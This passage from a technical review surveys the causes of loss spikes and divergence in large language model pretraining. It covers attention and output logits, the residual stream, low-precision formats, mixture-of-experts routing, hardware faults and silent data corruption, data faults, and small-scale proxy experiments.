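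It isn't clear that developers should prevent every instability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use instead of Adam, in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026). When they raised the learning rate partway through training in models of 22 and 130 million parameters, the loss could rise at first and still end lower. Bai and colleagues classify spikes as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic, but say that telling them apart precisely is still an open problem.

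### Which mechanism causes the spikes in large runs?

Nobody has established which of these mechanisms, if any, causes the spikes in the largest runs. Farid lists this as an open problem and includes among the candidates crossings of the stability threshold, catapults, and escapes (where noise or an outside push throws the model out of its valley).

PaLM's spikes disappeared when engineers replayed the training but skipped a few hundred batches. If the model had been far over the threshold, almost any data should have made it spike. So if crossing the threshold caused the spikes, either the model was only slightly over it, so the choice of batch mattered, or the batch itself pushed the model over.

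Measurements just before and after a spike could distinguish between the candidate explanations. A catapult should leave the curvature lower than before the spike. Under Bai and colleagues' mechanism, the second moments should keep falling after the gradients begin to rise, and under Molybog and colleagues' theory, some early layers should be nearly frozen. Bai and colleagues found their curvature measurements too computationally demanding for models much larger than 200 million parameters, but the less demanding measure used on OLMo-2 7B might make the test practical. The test would need a checkpoint saved shortly before a spike that recurs reliably. K2-Horizon's checkpoint at step 199,500, from which most attempts failed about 40 steps later, would be a good place to start.

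## Which parts of the network become unstable, and what stabilises them?

The learning rate and the optimiser affect the whole network, but instability usually starts in one part of it. Developers have traced it to four places: the attention logits, the output logits, the residual stream that links the layers, and the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Low-precision arithmetic makes the instability worse in several of these places.

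### Attention logits

An attention layer contains many heads, and each head sets how much a token draws on every earlier token. Two weight matrices turn each token's hidden state (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) into a query $q$ and a key $k$. The logit for token $i$ drawing on token $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1.

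Doubling both matrices quadruples the logits, since the logits are products of queries and keys. If two earlier tokens have logits of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Quadrupling the logits to 8 and 0 gives the first token 99.97% of the weight. The softmax is now saturated. The gradient through it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which has fallen about 300-fold, so training can barely correct the head. Very large logits also make a head erratic. If a logit of 1,000 changes by 1%, the odds between that token and the others change by a factor of about 22,000.

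QK-norm prevents this by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. With the usual rescaling and 128 entries per vector, no logit can exceed $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$, although many designs include a learnable scaling factor that can raise this limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two mixture-of-experts models, says that this kind of normalisation made other protection for the attention logits unnecessary.

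Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with Muon, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. *QK Clip*, an essay by the method's developers, reports that attention logits exploded when the team scaled Muon up to hundreds of billions of parameters. Their remedy, QK-clip, checks the largest logit in each head, $S_{\max}$, after every training step. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-clip multiplies the head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt{\tau/S_{\max}}$. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, it halves both matrices, which brings that logit back to 100. The general formula on Kimi's website also allows the scaling to be split unequally between the two matrices.

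An older remedy, soft-capping, squashes the logits after the multiplication. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's technical report, the Kimi K2 team found it insufficient because the products can grow too large before the cap applies.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In an earlier medium-sized run with plain Muon, the logits quickly passed 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary on the report. The commentary adds that 12.7% of K2's heads triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps and that none did afterwards. A single run can't show how many spikes K2 would have had without the clip, but the result was convincing enough for NVIDIA to build the method into its training library, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes.

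QK-clip can also cause problems when several query heads share one set of keys, as they do in many models to save memory. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model trained with Muon, describes preliminary experiments in which clipping shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. This probably happened because every query head in the group can trigger a cut to the shared weights. For example, if eight heads each cut them by 10% in one step, the weights shrink by 57%. The team had to divide the cuts between queries and keys in a way that accounted for the sharing.

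### Output logits

A model with stable attention can still become unstable at its last layer. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used QK-norm in every run in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* to rule out attention as a cause, and many of their models still diverged.

The output layer holds one row of weights, $e_i$, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit for that token is $z_i=e_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. The gradient for a row is

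$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}=(p_i-y_i)\,h$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the $y_i$, which means that the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged.

Adam breaks this balance because it divides each gradient by its own typical size. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, the gradients along some direction might be −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to zero. If their typical sizes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, Adam turns them into −1, 1 and 2, which add up to 2. Token frequencies differ enormously, so the typical sizes do too, and the average row can drift in one direction for the whole run, shifting all the logits with it.

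In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the gradients. But most training uses bf16, in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is 2 just above 256 and 8 just above 1,024. Logits of 0.2 and 0.7 give probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. Adding 256 to both logits gives 256.2 and 256.7, which both round to 256, so the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5. Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit first to avoid overflow, but by then rounding has removed the difference.

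#### Time-bomb divergences

Chen and colleagues trained 404-million-parameter models at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. They used 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered most efficient for that size. Two runs had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the one with the higher learning rate rose steadily and never came back down. The team calls this a time-bomb spike. In 28-million-parameter models, runs of 4 billion tokens ended before any sign of trouble, but runs of 16 billion tokens at the same learning rate failed.

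To test whether rounding was responsible, the team changed only the precision of the output layer. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, with five random seeds per setting. They counted a run as failed if, during its second half, the loss was at least 0.01 above the run's best at three evaluations in a row. The middle row of the table is the usual arrangement. A dash means the team reported no result for that setting.

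| Output layer | Rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 failed |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 32-bit weights | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All 16-bit | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

This is unusually good evidence of a cause because the experiment changes only the numerical precision. The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs stayed stable. In the 16-bit runs, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

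It is less clear how much this explains in large runs. A learning rate of 0.1 is 500 times the peak rate of DeepSeek's larger V4 model, though small models tolerate higher rates. The team also used small batches and no weight decay, because both make the failure happen sooner. They acknowledge that the findings may not fully apply to spikes in larger models at normal settings.

#### Four ways to control the drift

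The best-known remedy is z-loss, which Google introduced for PaLM. It adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,(\ln Z)^2,\qquad Z=\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

with $\lambda$ usually 0.0001. Shifting every logit by 256 raises $\ln Z$ by 256, and from a starting point near zero this adds a penalty of about 6.6, more than twice a typical training loss. So z-loss penalises exactly the shift that cross-entropy ignores.

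*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) proposes subtracting the average row of the output embedding matrix from every row after each training step. This method has no setting to tune and, in exact arithmetic, doesn't change the model's predictions. The paper also proposes a softer version, which adds a small penalty on the squared length of the average row.

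As a third method, Chen and colleagues propose training the output layer by gradient descent with momentum and keeping AdamW for everything else. Without Adam's division, the gradients still add up to zero, so the average row doesn't drift. The momentum has to be high. A momentum of 0.99 worked better than 0.9 at every learning rate tested, probably because rare tokens learn too slowly with lower momentum.

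A fourth option is to compute the output layer in 32 bits. This removes the rounding directly, but the output layer is one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model, and 32-bit arithmetic is much slower.

The first three methods all prevented time-bombs in the 28-million-parameter tests and kept the rounding error small. In a separate set of 404-million-parameter runs, AdamW alone was stable up to a learning rate of 0.145, centring up to 0.175, z-loss up to 0.21, and momentum at every rate up to 0.3, the highest tested. At the lowest rate, 0.1, z-loss had the best final loss (3.161, compared with 3.172 for centring and 3.186 for momentum). With an output layer entirely in 16 bits, momentum was stable but ended with a noticeably higher loss than the other two. So momentum allows the widest range of learning rates, but z-loss and centring do just as well at moderate ones. Many recipes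 already include z-loss, so some large runs may never have been exposed to this failure.

#### Sudden spikes at the output

Those 404-million-parameter runs were from a second part of the study, which looked at short spikes from which the loss recovers. These models lacked the learnable scaling factors that most normalisation layers have. Adding the factors greatly reduced the spikes in all five pairs of runs the team compared.

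At the peak of one spike, the model had to finish the word "Commandery" and gave the right ending so little probability that the loss on that token was 610. Replacing only the previous token with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens eliminated the major spikes but slowed learning. When the team instead skipped the batches that set off spikes and restored the optimiser's earlier state, new spikes soon followed.

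PaLM's engineers had more success with skipping, perhaps because they went back further and skipped more batches.

### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding (the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token). Before a layer uses the stream, a normalisation step divides the stream by its standard deviation. If the values in the stream are very small, this division magnifies both them and the gradient that passes back through the step.

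Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, work out how much a layer can magnify the gradient. For the feed-forward part of a layer, which consists of two weight matrices with a simple function between them, the factor is at most about

$$1+\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt d+\sqrt{d_{\text{ff}}}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the weights in the two matrices, $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the residual stream, $d$ is the width of the stream, and $d_{\text{ff}}$ is the width of the hidden layer between the two matrices. Keeping this factor small requires small weights in the layers and large values in the residual stream.

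The standard way of choosing initial weights satisfies only the first condition. In a model with 32 layers, $d=4{,}096$ and $d_{\text{ff}}=16{,}384$, it gives the first matrix and the embeddings a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the second matrix an eighth of that. The factor for the first layer can then be as high as 47. Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt d$, which is 64, lowers this limit to 1.7. The original transformer of 2017 did this, but later implementations dropped the step. Without it, the embeddings shrink as the model gets wider, which may be one reason larger models are less stable.

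In tests on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, loss spikes occurred with the standard design and with a published remedy that shrinks the embeddings' gradients but leaves the stream small. They did not occur with two methods that enlarge the stream. At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps and the run failed, while the model with scaled embeddings trained normally. At a third of that rate, the two performed about equally well (perplexities of 15.12 and 15.25 on one test). The main benefit of scaled embeddings was that they made the higher rate usable, which lowered the perplexity to 14.47.

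The derivation gives only an upper limit on the factor, and the example above applies that limit to the initial weights, though the 13-billion-parameter model failed only after thousands of steps. The derivation also assumes that sudden growth of the gradient causes the spikes. Takase and colleagues advise combining their conditions with other remedies, such as the one from PaLM.

DeepSeek faced a related problem when it widened the residual stream of its V4 models to four parallel copies, which a small matrix mixes at every layer. An earlier version of this design was often unstable with many layers, because growth in the signal compounds from layer to layer. If every layer enlarged the signal by 10%, 61 layers would enlarge it about 335-fold. DeepSeek therefore forces the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Neither a matrix of this kind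 nor a product of several can enlarge the stream.

### Low-precision number formats

Newer chips can multiply 8-bit and 6-bit numbers, which are coarser than bf16 but faster to multiply. These chips also support microscaling formats, in which a block of 32 numbers shares one scaling factor. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly a thousand language models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters in different formats. Every bf16 run converged, but in the microscaling formats the larger models that trained for longer often diverged and did not recover. The loss rose abruptly, usually after the gradient norm had been rising gradually for some time.

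The team traced part of the problem to the normalisation layers, whose learned weights tend to be nearly equal. The largest number in one 8-bit format is 448. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.885, 0.897 and 0.904. The chip multiplies them by a shared power of 2, in this case 512, which gives about 453, 459 and 463. These all exceed the limit, so it stores each as 448, which converts back to a weight of 0.875. This error biases the gradient because it makes every weight in the block too small at every step, whereas ordinary rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel.

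A biased gradient also lowers the stability threshold. If the error can be as large as $\zeta$ times the true gradient, training on a bowl with curvature $a$ is certain to be stable only if

$$|1-\eta a|+\eta a\,\zeta\le 1$$

With no error, the condition gives the familiar limit of $\eta a=2$. At $\eta a=1.5$, it allows an error of up to a third of the gradient. Networks tend to train close to the limit, where the condition allows only a small error. But the condition is stricter than necessary. In the team's small test network, training tended to fail only when the error was about twice as large as the gradient.

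The team also tried switching to 32-bit arithmetic in a run of this test network that would have diverged at about step 5,090. Switching at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. K2-Horizon's engineers likewise got past a recurring spike only by going back further in training.

Other interventions suggest that the clustered weights are only part of the cause. Storing the normalisation weights in a more precise format delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. The most direct test of the explanation was to enlarge the shared range so that no values hit the limit, and this didn't help at all. The team suggests that the change added too little precision to make a difference. Training was also unstable with an 8-bit format that avoids the limit.

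Two fixes worked in the language models. The first keeps the normalisation layers and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) in bf16. The second uses low precision to make predictions but not to compute gradients. With the first fix and the better of the two 8-bit formats, models of up to 540 million parameters reached a final loss within 0.002 of the loss with bf16.

QK-norm, a remedy for large attention logits, can itself destabilise 8-bit training because its normalisation layers are among those that can suddenly hit the limit.

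### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models have an additional weak point, because a tiny change in the router's scores can send a token through entirely different weights.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the most detailed account of the resulting instability at very large scale. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Rolling back after a spike helped for a while, but the spikes returned. The engineers found that spikes always occurred with outliers, which are extreme values, inside the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

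The engineers adopted two remedies. One, Anticipatory Routing, chooses the experts for a batch using the model's weights from some steps earlier, while everything else uses the current weights. This stops a change in the network from immediately altering the routing, which could in turn change the network further at the next step. Because Anticipatory Routing makes training about 20% slower, the engineers used it only when needed. When a monitor detected a spike, it rolled the run back a short way, switched Anticipatory Routing on for a while, and then resumed normal training.

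The other remedy limits the values inside each expert. The experts use a function called SwiGLU, which multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. If both become ten times larger, the product becomes a hundred times larger. DeepSeek limited one number to between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so the product can't go far beyond 100.

DeepSeek says in its report that both methods keep training stable without making the model worse, but it calls a full theoretical understanding of them "an open question". It says it published the methods so that others could investigate.

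*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports ten loss spikes in much smaller experiments, across three runs that used AdamW for the router and Muon for most of the other weights. At each spike, the busiest expert in the first expert layer was receiving 7.2 to 7.8 times its fair share of tokens, compared with 2.3 to 2.8 times late in the same runs. Runs that used a single optimiser for the router and those weights had no spikes at the chosen learning rates. The measurements don't show whether the imbalance caused the spikes or only occurred alongside them. In DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule assigns tokens to experts in the first three expert layers, so no feedback between router and experts can develop there.

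*InfiX-V1* (2026), a November 2026 report on a mixture-of-experts model with 209 billion parameters, attributes most of the model's spikes to low numerical precision and outliers. Its developers, InfiX AI, moved three small calculations from 16 to 32 bits:

- **Router scores.** In bf16, two close scores can round to the same number, which changes the choice of expert.
- **Token counts.** The software counts the tokens that each expert receives in order to even out the load. Above 256, bf16 can't represent odd numbers, and around 10,000 it can represent only every 64th number.
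- **Position encoding.** The model marks each token's position by rotating its queries and keys. Doing this in bf16 caused noticeably more spikes, especially early in training.

The developers also limited the values inside some experts, but only after clear spikes had appeared. The outliers were in the last three layers, where 99% of values were below 10, so a limit of 16 affected almost nothing else. The loss rose briefly after the change and then fell below that of a run without the limit. InfiX-V1 never needed a rollback or an emergency cut in the learning rate, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this difference can't be attributed to the precision changes alone.

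DeepSeek and InfiX AI agree about the outliers but emphasise different causes. These causes may be parts of the same process, since rounding that sends a token to the wrong expert is also a routing problem. Nobody has tested whether 32-bit routing would have made Anticipatory Routing unnecessary.

### Which remedies came from a known cause?

Centring and the use of momentum at the output layer follow directly from the algebra of the gradient. QK-norm and DeepSeek's limits on mixing the residual stream also use simple mathematics to cap how large a particular quantity can grow. InfiX AI uses 32-bit token counts because of how bf16 stores numbers.

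Several other remedies were in use before anyone had explained why they worked. Google's engineers introduced z-loss in 2022 after seeing the logits grow, and the evidence that rounding makes this growth harmful came four years later. Developers multiplied embeddings by $\sqrt d$ in 2017 and then stopped, well before Takase and colleagues worked out why this helped. Their analysis also correctly predicted that one published remedy would fail. QK-clip is only partly explained, because it controls a quantity that is known to cause trouble but doesn't address why Muon makes that quantity grow.

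Anticipatory Routing and the limits on SwiGLU came mostly from trial and error, guided by the observation that outliers accompany spikes. Yet both were used in a run with 1.6 trillion parameters, one of the hardest tests, while the evidence for momentum at the output layer comes from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and the evidence for scaled embeddings from models of up to 13 billion. Developers of large models can't afford to test each remedy separately at full size, so they tend to use several at once. This is a sensible precaution, but when a run goes well they can't tell which remedies it needed.

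## How much trouble comes from hardware, software and data?

Some problems in a large run come from chips that fail or miscalculate, bugs in the training software, or faulty or badly mixed data, rather than from the optimiser or the design of the network. Broken hardware causes most of the interruptions, but engineers have automated the response to nearly all of them. Faults that don't stop the run are harder to deal with, because they can produce the same loss spikes as an unstable optimiser.

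### How often hardware stops a run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Each chip on its own was fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate at about one per 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous use. But the chips work in step, so one failure usually stops them all. If a single chip runs for $M$ hours between failures on average, and failures are independent, a job on $N$ chips runs for an average of

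$$T=\frac{M}{N}$$

hours between interruptions. That gives 3 hours for 16,384 chips and 3 minutes for a million. The chance of getting through $t$ hours without an interruption is $e^{-t/T}$, so a job the size of Llama 3's would complete a full day undisturbed about once in 2,600 tries. The same arithmetic applies to network cables. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate that links lasting five years on average would still stop a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour.

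Hardware seems to have become somewhat more reliable since Llama 3. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. At the newer rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes, but Meta's figure for that scale is every 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the gap. It may be because new clusters fail more often at first, as OpenAI's engineers found with GPT-4.5.

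On 32,000 GPUs, Meta still spent 95 to 97% of the time training. On 100,000, each restart took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. The team divided the job into groups of several thousand GPUs, each training its own copy of the model on part of the batch. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This cut the pause to about 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

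These failures delay training but rarely threaten the model, because the run resumes from a checkpoint. Only three of the interruptions counted for Llama 3 needed significant manual work.

### When a chip gives wrong answers

Other failures give no clear signal. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) calls these "implicit failures", a category that includes jobs that hang, slow down or deviate from the expected course of training for no obvious reason. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance detected 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months, so about one in seven was implicit.

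The most troublesome kind of fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite reports that it disrupted training once every week or two for Google's Gemini models and six times in 54 days for Llama 3. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

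The damage depends on which bit of a number changes. In bf16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives 0.504, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about $1.7\times10^{38}$. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits on purpose while training small language models, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, mostly caused brief bumps or none at all. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, sometimes raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$. But in *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that forward-pass faults in the computation of queries and keys had lasting effects on training.

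Many of the resulting spikes looked like ordinary instability. The best clue was a sudden jump in the largest attention logit, which normally changes smoothly from step to step.

Gradient clipping contained most of the damage, but it can also erase the whole gradient. If one corrupted value makes the gradient norm infinite, the clipping factor becomes zero, and the optimiser then moves on momentum alone. In a large job, a single faulty chip could waste a step's work by thousands of working ones, though Altenbernd and colleagues tested only one GPU.

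Corruption from real defects is often subtler. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. During pretraining the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights gradually drifted apart. This drift may be harmless. In fine-tuning, most models from the failed machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more than one trained with a different random seed did. But on some machines the fine-tuning loss spiked, once too near the end for the model to recover. That model scored zero on a reading test, compared with 91% for the one trained on the healthy machine.

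### The bug in GPT-4.5's training run

OpenAI said in a 2025 video that its team spent about a year preparing to pretrain GPT-4.5, with several large trial runs, and still started the real run with many unresolved problems. Some problems appeared only at full scale. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business column about the video, reports that the cluster was large enough for OpenAI to see kinds of hardware failure that the manufacturers had never seen.

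At one point, engineers had several unexplained problems and voted on the likely cause. "The one that turned out to be the bug got the least votes", a team member recalled, as quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. The team had suspected its own, more complex code, but the bug was in the summation function of PyTorch, the widely used library on which the training software was built. Hamamoto adds that the bug made the function access the wrong memory, but only when the data had certain distributions and sent the program down a rarely used path. Fixing it solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

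The crashes came only once every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have dismissed them. They might never have appeared in a smaller run. If every chip is equally likely to trigger a bug, a bug that appears every 1,000 steps on 50,000 chips would appear only every 100,000 steps on 500 chips.

OpenAI later had the opposite problem, a single set of symptoms with two causes. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes strange crashes in a data service that supports ChatGPT but is not part of training. Engineers at first ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes happened in several regions. They saw that there were two groups of crashes only when they analysed a year of them together. One group came from a single faulty machine, and the other from an 18-year-old bug in a public software library. The bug caused a crash only if an interruption arrived within a window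 of about $10^{-10}$ seconds, a chance of about one in 100 million each time. But an overloaded machine had 10,000 such chances a second, enough for a crash about every three hours.

### Can bad data make a run diverge?

Web text contains random strings, such as the codes that identify software versions, and developers have long suspected that this noise destabilises training. Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Oxford and Meta tested this by inserting random tokens into clean text (*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, 2026). They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds per setting, and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

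Noisy tokens could make training diverge, and the risk rose with the share of noise. For a 540-million-parameter model, no run diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, but all 20 runs diverged at 70%. Larger models were more sensitive, mainly because they had more layers, while making the network wider had little effect. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise.

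Noise that repeated the same five tokens did the most harm, whichever five they were, and noise drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000 tokens did much less. This probably explains why a 2025 study by Ru and colleagues, which drew its noise from the whole vocabulary, found no divergence.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way to tell these failures from those caused by a high learning rate. They measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000, just as the first runs were beginning to diverge:

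| | Too high a learning rate | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attention logit above which some runs diverge | about 4,000 | about 1,800 |
| Size of the weights | grows with the learning rate | does not grow with the noise |

Even when noise made every run diverge, the logits stayed below 4,000. So a run that diverges with a largest logit between the two thresholds probably has a data problem. These thresholds held for several model sizes and for mixture-of-experts models, but they apply to settings rather than individual runs, and some runs above a threshold stayed stable. The thresholds also depend on the time of measurement. An earlier study of high learning rates put the limit at 10,000 at step 2,000.

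None of these models used QK-norm. Adding it prevented every divergence, even with 70% noise. It also kept the logits small, so the test is of little use for the many recent models that include QK-norm. The noise is still worth removing, because even the stable runs ended with a higher loss on clean text.

### Two data faults in Marin 32B

Faults in the data can also mislead developers without making the model unstable. Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, found two such faults during the mid-training of a 32-billion-parameter model.

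The first fault involved GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The mathematics data included a file of GSM8K's test questions. The developers had changed their software to exclude that file, but the cluster still held a cached copy from before the change. The model therefore trained on the answers, yet it scored only 54.7%, about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The standard prompt marks each calculation with special tags, which the leaked solutions lacked. The model had learned the untagged solutions so well that it assigned a very low probability to the tagged versions. With prompts in the leaked format, its score looked much more reasonable.

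The second fault was in the shuffle. To save memory, the software calculated the position of each training example instead of storing a shuffled list:

$$p(x)=(ax+b)\bmod N$$

Here $x$ is an example's position in the training order, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. If $a$ and $N$ share no factor greater than 1, every example appears exactly once, but the order may be far from random. With a million examples and $a=7$, a batch of 1,000 is drawn from a stretch of 7,000 neighbouring examples, which may all come from similar sources. Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but its validation loss (the loss on held-out text) held steady. The developers concluded that the data had changed and the model was fine.

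The developers went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with a better shuffle and different mathematics data. The training loss no longer shifted, validation losses improved, and the GSM8K score rose to 69.1%. Because they changed the shuffle and the data at the same time, nobody can say how much of the gain came from removing the test questions.

### Telling the causes apart

Engineers usually start with a replay from a checkpoint, sometimes on other hardware or with different data.

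| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the steps on other hardware | The spike disappears | A hardware fault or a timing bug |
| Repeat the steps on other hardware | The spike returns | The weights, the data or a repeatable bug |
| Repeat with different data | The spike disappears | The original data, combined with the state of the model |
| Compare training and validation loss | Only the training loss shifts | A change in the data or their order |
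| Compare training and validation loss | Both rise | Damage to the model |

A replay can be as short as one step. Altenbernd and colleagues monitored the size of the optimiser's updates and recomputed the latest step whenever it jumped. On healthy hardware, the second result should match the first. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34. Recomputation brought it back to 3.26 and slowed training by about 1%. The test was a little easier than real conditions, because the team switched the fault off during recomputation, and a real fault might recur.

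Each of these tests can mislead, because rounding varies between runs and two runs can disagree without any fault. When Meta checks suspect servers, it therefore runs the same short training job on each, using slower settings that make the results fully repeatable, and looks for any server whose checkpoint differs.

A defective chip can also pass tests. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 defective GPUs from a production cluster, reports that standard tests miss more than 60% of defective devices, partly because many fail only on particular training data. Ma and colleagues found that close monitoring made a machine less busy, and that one machine which had made errors at every step made them only rarely when monitored. OpenAI's engineers could not reproduce the fault on their bad machine in several weeks of testing, although the crashes stopped when they removed it. A successful restart is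 also weak evidence of what caused a failure. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery from failures, cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures.

Comparing copies of the model across a cluster catches some corruption. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani recommended this check in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (2023), after finding that faulty hardware had caused strange errors in their own runs. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that it can miss an error in the gradient, because the error spreads to every copy when the chips combine their gradients, leaving all the copies with the same wrong weights.

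Corruption is hardest to diagnose when it happened before the checkpoint was saved. Every replay then starts from damaged weights and may fail at the same step even on healthy chips, as it would if the optimiser were unstable. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint would remove the problem in either case. K2-Horizon's engineers got past their recurring spikes this way, so the replays alone can't rule out an earlier hardware fault.

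The result of changing the data can be just as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues show four runs with 15% noise that differed only in their random seed, and two diverged. If a setting fails half the time, one successful run with new data could easily be luck, and three successes in a row would still happen by chance one time in eight.

Validation loss can also miss a fault. The weights on Ma and colleagues' defective machines drifted while the loss looked normal. Marin's developers found the leaked test questions only because one benchmark score was strangely low and depended heavily on the prompt's format.

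## Can small experiments show how a large run will behave and how to set it up?

Finding the cause of a failure in a large run is slow and often inconclusive, so developers first train small, cheap models, called proxies, to see how a large one will behave and look for problems. They also use proxies to choose the learning rate, network design and training data. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, calls this practice "ubiquitous" but warns that the results are not always reliable.

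### Making small models fail like large ones

Small models usually train stably at settings that make large ones fail, so instability is hard to study with small experiments. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised the learning rate until small models failed too. They trained models of many sizes at seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens.

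They condensed the seven results for each model into one number, the learning-rate sensitivity:

$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\min\big(L(\eta_i),L_0\big)-L_{\min}\right]$$

Here $L(\eta_i)$ is the final loss at each of the $k$ learning rates and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest of them. $L_0$ is the loss before training, which limits how much a diverged run can add to the sensitivity. Suppose $L_0$ is 10.4 and five of seven runs end at 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The sensitivity is 2.2 if the other two diverge and 0.2 if they end at 3.3 and 3.5.

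Two instabilities known from very large models also appeared in small ones. Without QK-norm, the attention logits grew until training diverged, and larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With QK-norm, even a model with 1.2 billion parameters could be trained at a learning rate of 0.3. The second instability, a drift of the output logits, appeared even in a model with 2.4 million parameters, 225,000 times smaller than PaLM. Z-loss prevented the drift there too.

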